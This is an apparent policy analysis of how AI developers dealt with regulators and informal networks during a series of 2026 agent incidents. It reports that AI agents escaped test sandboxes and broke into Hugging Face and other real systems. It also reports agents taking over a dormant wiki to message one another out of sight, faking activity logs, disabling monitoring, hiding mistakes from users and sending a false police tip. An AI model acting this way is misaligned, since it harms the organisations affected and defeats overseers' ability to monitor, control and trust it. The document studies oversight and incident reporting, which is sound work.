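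Markussen and Tyran conclude that the benefit of choosing a rule can't be taken for granted. They name about two dozen papers that find a benefit, 11 with mixed or insignificant results, and five others that find no benefit or a loss, at least for some participants. The tally doesn't measure the size of the effects, and journals tend to prefer positive results. Two of the findings are relevant to AI companies. In a 2020 experiment by Carlo Gallier, voting made supporters of a penalty more cooperative and the people they outvoted less cooperative by about the same amount, so there was no overall gain. In work by Thomas Jensen and Markussen, voting helped groups of two or four much more than groups of ten, because people learn more from each vote in a small group.

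Larger-scale evidence is too broad to resolve much about imposed rules. *Macro-Level Institutions and Micro-Level Economic Behavior* (2024) combines 1,126 laboratory experiments with measures of government in 51 countries. Helpful and cooperative behaviour was associated with more effective government and with lighter regulation, which gives some support to both supporters and critics of imposed rules. The measures also do not record who chose the rules.

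### From students to companies with lawyers

Nearly all of these experiments observed individuals playing for small sums, often for under two hours. A handful of AI companies worth billions of dollars differ from them in some ways that would strengthen the effects and in others that would weaken them.

Some of the differences should make choice matter more. There are only a few frontier developers, and each can see what the others say in public about a law, so rivals learn more from one company's support for a rule than they would from one vote in a crowd. Developers also depend on one another in the way that seems to bring out the effect, because one that slows down to test a model loses less if the others slow down too.

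The sense of ownership that comes from voting is harder to picture in a company. The lawyer who decides whether an agent's escape is reportable is not one of the policy staff who argued for the law in Sacramento. That lawyer will look at the wording of the statute and the risk of being sued, and neither depends on whether the company liked the bill. Any loyalty the company has to the rule could affect the decision only through a manager's instructions or the habits of the office. The engineers who first notice a problem are probably more like the students and the Haifa parents, since their willingness to speak up depends on what they think is right and what they expect colleagues to do.

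A legislature also differs from a computer that imposes a fine at random, because people may accept a law they opposed if they accept the process that made it. Companies can resist in ways the students could not, such as lobbying for amendments, moving the work elsewhere or going to court, while still complying with the letter of the law.

The experiments mostly measured obedience, and relying on an oversight body involves more than that. The groups in Copenhagen come closest to showing reliance, because they had to choose which system to live under, and they cared a great deal about what it cost. A weak penalty without consent probably achieves little, and consent adds least where the penalty is already strong, but I would be wary of drawing anything more precise from laboratory experiments.

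### How far AI companies chose their rules

In the laboratory sense, AI developers did not choose their rules, because they had no vote, but several came close. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed it, but said it would prefer a federal standard. The law required little new of the company, because Anthropic had been publishing its own safety framework since 2023.

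In a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI warned against burdening smaller companies with duties meant for large ones: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against the bill, though OpenAI's chief strategy officer has disputed that description. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to go further by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger security throughout development.

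OpenAI said it wanted to raise the safety bar across the industry, but there are other possible reasons for the change. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs would fall hardest on newer competitors and could shield established firms from competition, though he added that the safety protections might still be needed. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. The students in the experiments could not use their votes to gain an advantage over one another, because the fine fell on everyone equally. A company can back a rule because it suits its position in the market, and such support gives its rivals little reason to expect cooperation.

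In Europe, developers helped write the code of practice for general-purpose models, which spells out one way to meet the duties set by the AI Act, including how quickly to report a serious incident. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission received the final text in July 2025, and companies could then decide whether to sign it.

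Most of the large Western developers signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission's list of August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The big Chinese developers were not on the list.

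Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still binds it, as it binds every company that offers such models in the EU. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies. Developers could therefore choose how to comply, but the duty to comply was imposed on them. This puts Meta roughly in the position of Gallier's outvoted players, who became less cooperative, and the signatories closer to that of the supporters.

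If the signatories turn out to report more than Meta does, selection will be hard to rule out, as it was for Dal Bó and colleagues. Companies that already had incident procedures had less to lose by signing. Regulators also won't disregard signatures at random, which would help isolate the effect of signing.

A rough substitute is to follow one company under two sets of rules. OpenAI signed the European code and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, lobbied against the Californian law. If consent matters much, the company should be more forthcoming with the AI Office than with Cal OES. The comparison would be suggestive at best, because the two regimes define incidents differently and carry very different fines, but it avoids comparing careful companies with careless ones.

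## How AI developers have used the official channels

In 2026 OpenAI seems to have told the AI Office more than it told Cal OES. Signing a code of practice may have made the company more forthcoming, but the apparent difference could also arise because officials in Brussels have talked far more about what they receive. Going through the year's events in order is therefore more informative than comparing the two bodies. For each event, this section considers whether the developer only filed what a rule required, gave an oversight body more than that, or changed its conduct because of the body.

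### An allegation and an offer

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog first accused a developer of breaking it. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI had promised in the framework to add safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that rating, but had launched the model without them. The California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so launching without the promised safeguards would violate it.

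OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work unaided for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It also conceded that the wording was ambiguous. California later sued the company over other events, so the suit does not settle whether OpenAI complied. The episode shows only that OpenAI published a framework. Whether it followed that framework depends on how one reads a sentence the company wrote.

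In May OpenAI issued its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document meant to satisfy both California's law and the European code of practice. It kept the older Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond what the law requires. Separating legal promises from voluntary ones leaves a watchdog with fewer commitments to hold the company to, although OpenAI may simply have wanted one text for two regulators. Under the new framework, staff, users, regulators or the press may bring an incident to light, a response team investigates, and the company then decides whether any law requires it to report. Nobody outside the company can check that decision until someone outside learns of the incident.

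OpenAI's most voluntary dealing with a regulator also dates from May. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the company offered the European Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, on its own initiative. The Commission had by then met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but had not yet discussed access, and its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say whether it had asked for any. No rule required OpenAI's offer, so it counts as reliance, though it also earned the company public praise from Brussels. In the same month, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, and the company sent the AI Office no formal report about the episode.

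### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff had already shut the agent out without knowing whose it was. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents, built on two of its models, had carried out the attack.

On 31 July senior European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each privately informed them of incidents before the public knew, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. Anthropic had announced its three cases of unauthorised access the day before. Meta made a similar disclosure on 6 August and blamed the incident on a configuration error during testing by an outside firm, according to SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

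Fear of an immediate penalty cannot explain the early notices, because the AI Office could not fine anyone until 2 August. But both companies knew it would gain that power within days, and the duty to report serious incidents had already applied for a year.

In the United States, OpenAI communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to a spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Cal OES had considered the event by the August hearing, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had filed a report with the agency.

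### Whether the law required a report

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, but lawyers on both sides of the Atlantic disagree about whether the law required it to. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI was complying with a legal duty or volunteering the information.

KQED said flatly that California's SB 53 did not require a report, but it read the law's exception for tests too broadly. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes only that a report was "arguably" not required. Only the law's deception category could apply, and all three of its conditions must hold.

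The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents got around their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. That may qualify, but they may simply have used every means they could find. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local later reported faked activity logs, which strengthen the case for deception.

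The behaviour must also have occurred outside a test designed to produce it, which it probably did, since OpenAI had not planned an attack on a real company. Lastly, the event must demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to show, since nobody was hurt, the financial damage was limited, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk to some extent.

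Cal OES can therefore defend its conclusion on that last condition. Arnold and Llerena see a larger problem, which is that a developer often cannot know whether a model deceived it, or how much risk that implies, until someone has investigated. A reporting duty should start that investigation, but California's applies only after the answer is known. Even a required report has to contain little more than the date and a short summary.

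In Europe the dispute is about whether the AI Act applies to tests at all. Bastians and Herbosch concluded in October that the break-in was reportable. In August, Küsters had concluded that it was not, for two reasons, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market, whereas this model was unreleased and the test was internal.

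Both grounds have weaknesses. The exemption does not cover real-world testing (MLex, 2026), and an escaped agent acts on real systems, though nobody has settled whether an accident counts as real-world testing. Only one of the two models was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so OpenAI was already the provider of the other. But OpenAI has said the unreleased model was mainly responsible. Küsters's argument would be strongest for an incident that involved only unreleased models. Such incidents could include the most serious ones, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. This fits Bastians and Herbosch's warning that future incidents may not be reportable.

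For July, the case for a duty to report looks somewhat stronger than the case against. Given the disputed duty and the new power to impose fines, a careful lawyer would probably have advised telling the AI Office either way. The notice is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI trusted the office, even on Küsters's reading.

### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq (2026) gives 29 August, which is too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's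 *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and her post may be the source of the later date.

The Commission required about ten developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, to answer questions about safety. It asked how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, what they did with those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

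The other requests concerned copyright. Mondaq counts more than 30 recipients, none of which had published the summary of training data that the Act had required since August 2025 or taken part in the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* gives Virkkunen's own figure as about 20. Added to the ten safety requests, that makes the total of about 30 that several news reports used. On either count, at least about 20 companies were not yet using the AI Office.

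According to Nemko Digital, Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Mätzler, who represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Developers in these talks may have valued the officials' advice, which would count as reliance. They may also have preferred informal questions to formal ones backed by the threat of fines.

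Virkkunen said in November that the companies that received the safety requests had replied. Their replies are evidence of compliance rather than reliance, because a provider that ignores a formal request risks a fine. But the Commission also sent them guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model, which is one of the few signs of an oversight body offering developers something they could use.

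### The German wiki

On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. The researchers found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

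Gizmodo reports that two anonymous sources told Reuters OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks. OpenAI denied a claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

OpenAI also sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Regnier confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived. He added that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan. The European code of practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The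 agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied.

The episode therefore shows that OpenAI filed a report, possibly after the deadline. The missing filing date also matters for judging the AI Office's role. If OpenAI reported before 4 September, it gave the office information that it was withholding from the public, and the office was working as a confidential channel should. If it reported later, the researchers had already done the office's work.

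Developers can also miss incidents, and an office that depends on their reports will miss them too. Küsters recounts that OpenAI's monitoring did not catch its agents coordinating before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the activity was discovered about two months later through an unrelated outage.

### OpenAI's own reporting scheme

After the wiki episode, OpenAI promised to set criteria for reporting unauthorised behaviour that falls short of a security breach. It published them on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of behaviour it had not intended, such as models hiding mistakes from users. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, employees can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it. CNA reported that OpenAI called the six reports an initial set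 that did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents its framework covers.

The framework covers bad behaviour that has not yet caused harm, which California's law leaves out. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and regulators see the same reports as the public, so the scheme is not reliance on an oversight body. It could later lead to reliance, since OpenAI said it would develop more objective criteria with regulators and others, and was working on ways to report incidents to the US government. The scheme does show that OpenAI changed its conduct, but the researchers and the press deserve the credit for that.

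On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations that its models might have affected, some of them run by governments, MeriTalk reported. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal named the US Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission among them. OpenAI contacted these agencies as owners of affected systems, so the notices resemble a courtesy more than a report to a supervisor. The company said it would generally withhold names where that protected the organisations, so any oversight body that wanted the full list would have to ask for it.

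### The tip sent to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

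Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is one of the clearest changes of conduct in the year's record, and no oversight body appears to have prompted it. A false tip marked as spam does not obviously fit any of California's four categories of reportable incident or the European definition of a serious incident. The safety laws therefore gave the police no clear right to prompt notice, though they had good reason to want it.

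Late reporting was common across the industry. Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express.

### Brussels asks again

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a further set of questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission sent the questions because it lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

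Three months into the AI Office's enforcement powers, the reports the companies had filed were too incomplete for officials to work out the number of incidents or judge the size of the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic answered on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The case would apparently concern a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could then avoid the dispute over whether the July incidents were reportable, because Article 55 also requires developers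 to assess and reduce risks that arise during model development.

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their incidents before disclosing them publicly, and they may now be the first to face proceedings. Officials would have learned of the incidents anyway from the public disclosures, but other developers may still take the case as a reason to report less.

### California goes to court

California obtained its information through its prosecutors. After the July break-in, a group of state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). In September, Bonta announced the formal investigation that led to the subpoena.

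According to IBTimes UK, Bonta's suit of 16 November alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. Both claims rest on older law rather than on SB 53, the statute California wrote for such companies. He is asking for court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total about $400,000. A court could count violations quite differently, but the orders and the claim on profits look far more important to OpenAI than the penalties.

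OpenAI counted more than 80 incidents, but the public record does not show how many of them it volunteered before the subpoena, so the episode does not prove that the company relies on oversight bodies. Bonta then used the figure against OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office also says that OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

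OpenAI disputes that account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

### What outsiders cannot count

Filings with Cal OES are confidential, and a count of zero reports in the summary due on 1 January 2027 would prove very little. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models, but Cal OES decided that it fell below the reporting threshold. If the worst incident was not reportable, most or all of the other 80 probably were not either. A less damaging case could still have qualified if a model had deceived its developer in a way that revealed a greater danger. But OpenAI could have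 lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and complied with the reporting rule without filing anything.

The count of 80 may also be too low. OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

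Other developers are even harder to judge. As of July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes from testing, and KQED noted that companies such as Google DeepMind and xAI might have had escapes they did not disclose. Most of the record concerns the companies that were most open or that other people caught, so it may not be representative of the rest.

### How the three positions fare

Dozens of companies ignored the training-data rule for a year, which is good evidence for people who expect imposed oversight bodies to have little practical effect. They can also cite OpenAI, which read its duties narrowly over RubyGems and knew about the German wiki but kept it from the public. But developers that wanted to give officials only the minimum would not have offered the Commission a model on their own initiative. California's record supports the skeptics less than it seems to, because a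 company can hardly be accused of merely formal compliance with a reporting duty that may not have covered any of its incidents.

Enforcement has worked well for getting information from developers. The companies answered the AI Office's formal requests, and Bonta's office learned of more than 80 incidents when the public had known of only a handful. The hopeful account also predicts that companies will start to bring matters to an oversight body by choice, but the record since August contains little of that. OpenAI's main voluntary step was a scheme for telling the public, which came after outsiders had exposed what it had kept quiet. No regulator has yet fined a developer over these incidents, so the effect of a penalty is untested. The effect of offering developers something useful is also almost untested, because the only service the AI Office is known to have offered with its requests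 is guidance on outside evaluations.

Developers' contacts give some support to the view that informal networks are decisive. Developers already in close dialogue with the Commission could avoid a formal request. Anthropic had met Commission officials several times by May, and in July it told them about its incidents before it told the public. After the break-in, OpenAI chose its own outside investigators and wrote directly to the organisations its agents had affected. However, outside researchers brought the German wiki and RubyGems cases to light, without help from these relationships.

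On the whole, the record suggests that regulators get information through enforcement and early warnings through good contacts with developers. There is little evidence that developers see the official channels as a place to get help. The Commission's planned proceedings will test this further. If developers that are not under investigation tell the AI Office less in 2027, the office will have a case but fewer early warnings like those it received in July.

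## The informal networks that AI developers rely on

If developers tell the AI Office less in 2027, people outside the companies will still learn a good deal about what goes wrong inside them. Rival developers warn one another about attacks. Government testers try models before the public can, and outside researchers read risk reports that the public sees only in part. Employees change jobs, and a few resign in public. Regulators benefit when this information reaches them, but they lose out when a developer decides that telling its usual contacts is enough.

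### What developers share with one another

The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, according to the congressional testimony of its executive director, Meserole (2026). All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out its scope. Sharing is voluntary, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

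The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A vulnerability might be a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. A threat is an attempt to break into or manipulate a model. Capabilities of concern include skill at cyberattacks, knowledge useful for biological weapons, and the ability to act without supervision.

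Most of the evidence that members use the agreement comes from the Forum itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and have used this material to write guidance about prompts that could have harmless or dangerous uses. The update contains no figures. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported a more specific case, in which the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, the training of a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part.

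Rivals can easily cooperate against model copying because they all lose money from it, and a company that reports an attempt is a victim with no wrongdoing to admit. In the reporting formula, c is small and b is large. A developer whose own agents have broken into someone else's servers is in the opposite position. The Forum's published examples do not include that case, although its definition of a vulnerability may be wide enough to cover it. Hugging Face, the target in July, is not a member, so it is not entitled to members' warnings. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, but it will start with other frontier developers.

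Outsiders also cannot tell what happens to a member that receives warnings but gives none, because the full agreement is not public, as a contributor to an online discussion notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. This kind of cooperation usually depends on how such members are treated. The same contributor suggests that company lawyers and press officers might let rival labs see sensitive safety research that they would never let the public see. In that case, the Forum would let labs share information that they would otherwise keep to themselves, and regulators would lose nothing by it.

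Competition law also limits this voluntary network, because rivals that exchange information risk breaking the law. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to stop that risk from deterring legitimate work on AI security. So even a voluntary network may need a statute to work well.

Some of what the companies know about distillation has reached the government. OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about it in February 2026, and in September the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published a warning about it with the FBI and CISA. It is not public whether that warning used any of the Forum's shared material. A Frontier Model Forum (2026) brief on sharing and incident reporting describes how a developer can brief an agency on a new capability or on early results from its own tests, with both sides agreeing on what is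 useful to share. This lets the developer control what officials hear, which a legal duty to report would prevent.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested the safety of each other's models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes. Anthropic concluded that one OpenAI model was better aligned than its own, and that two others readily cooperated with simulated requests for help with terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in a test of how often models make up facts. A rival has less reason than a hired evaluator to be lenient, and because the findings were public, regulators could read them too.

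### Government testers that work by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests how much AI models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It is a public body, but developers work with it voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* then listed all five major American labs as participants, but its five do not include Meta.

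The agreements allow joint research and tests before and after a model's release, according to CAISI's announcement. Developers often hand over versions with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. No law required these tests, which makes them some of the best evidence that developers will rely on a government body.

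The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

In June, soon after the May agreements, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, and to take down its announcement of the agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI supported the centre in talks with the administration and publicly called for it to have more resources and duties. OpenAI presumably finds the centre useful, and it may also have feared that security agencies, which were gaining influence over testing, might slow down a release.

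CAISI kept testing, but it had less independence and said little publicly. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October it was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

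Developers' voluntary testing therefore informs the federal government and few others. The public, including officials in California and Brussels, can no longer read the reports that CAISI used to publish. The British institute is better funded, but it too can test an American model only if the developer gives it access.

### Evaluators that a developer can drop

Developers have given some private evaluators extensive access. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and how dangerous that might be. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the risk that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. The four companies gave it their most capable internal models and a great deal of non-public information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*,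 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some involving escapes from test environments or attempts to cover their tracks. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Many of those incidents would probably fall below California's reporting threshold, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. METR has no legal powers, but it could publish a count of incidents before any regulator does.

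Anthropic has also asked METR to review its risk reports. For a review published in March, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the public text to match it. In May, METR published a review of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and again expected changes to the public text. Rewriting a risk assessment after outside criticism goes beyond paper compliance, but it does not show that the safeguards described in the assessment have changed.

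OpenAI gave outside researchers much less freedom after the July breach. It invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. The company set the terms, confined the investigation to the week when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents had been active for two months, and OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth.

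The time limit also led the researchers to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacks, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They judged that they could not analyze the vast amount of data manually in the time available. They noticed no cases of the model lying, but were not confident they would have caught it. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning.

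At a California Senate hearing in October, METR staff member Rif Saurous said that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Developers can restrict an evaluator's access or stop inviting it. METR has published 44 incidents, which suggests that this pressure has not silenced it, but outsiders cannot know what an evaluator chose to leave out. Developers with the most to hide can also decline to invite any evaluator. xAI and the Chinese developers did not participate in METR's joint assessment.

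When invited evaluators investigate incidents, they fill a gap rather than displace a regulator. European rules do not require an independent outside investigation of a reported incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. It also gives the EU's AI Office technical support and works with the British institute.

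Evaluation by invitation may soon become routine for more companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September agreed at the 3 December meeting to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Each company will apparently hire its own auditor, so the soft pressure will remain.

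### People who change jobs

Information and attitudes also move when people do. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues, advises California on how to put SB 53 into practice. By the time it came out, six of its 18 writers and advisers had moved to new employers:

| Person | Where they did the work | Where they work now |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Chen | University of Oxford | California Office of Emergency Services |
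| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball (adviser) | Foundation for American Innovation | OpenAI |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Carnegie Endowment | Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder |
| Stephen Clare | Independent | Coefficient Giving |
| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body |

Chen's move is the most likely to help an oversight body. Cal OES, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, now has someone who has studied frontier AI rules and knows the people who write about them. In the Karnataka experiments, a well-connected enforcer improved cooperation and a poorly connected one damaged it, so hiring from the field should make developers more willing to talk to the agency.

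Cuéllar's move raises the opposite concern. He co-led the expert group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose approach SB 53 follows, and then helped write advice on applying the law. He is now chief global affairs officer of Anthropic, which the law governs. In November, when Governor Newsom's panel proposed stricter rules, he said on Anthropic's behalf that the company was encouraged to see the panel advance the discussion of independent evaluation.

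Nothing suggests that either he or Ball shaped the advice to please a future employer, and the report openly discloses the moves. Capture in a small field seldom requires that kind of intent. The same few dozen people may draft a rule, advise the agency that applies it, and later represent a company subject to it. They read each other's work and may hesitate to attack someone who could be a colleague next year. They are also likely to share assumptions about which dangers matter, so people harmed in other ways may have nobody in the group to speak for them.

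Refusing to hire from the industry also has drawbacks. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to lead CAISI. The administration forced him out after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware, while other officials blamed the administration's feud with the company. Few people outside the large developers have trained a frontier model, so an agency that rejects people with that experience will struggle to judge what developers tell it.

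### Employees who speak out

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, bypassed the official channels. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with his concerns and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

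Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. They quickly spread his statements. His critics see this as a plan to win rules that would favour the largest companies. Within days the heads of rival labs had agreed that AI development should slow down, and the White House accord followed the same month. Anthropic had also disclosed that week a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems, so the resignation was not the only cause. Still, one post on X seems to have changed policy faster than any official filing in 2026.

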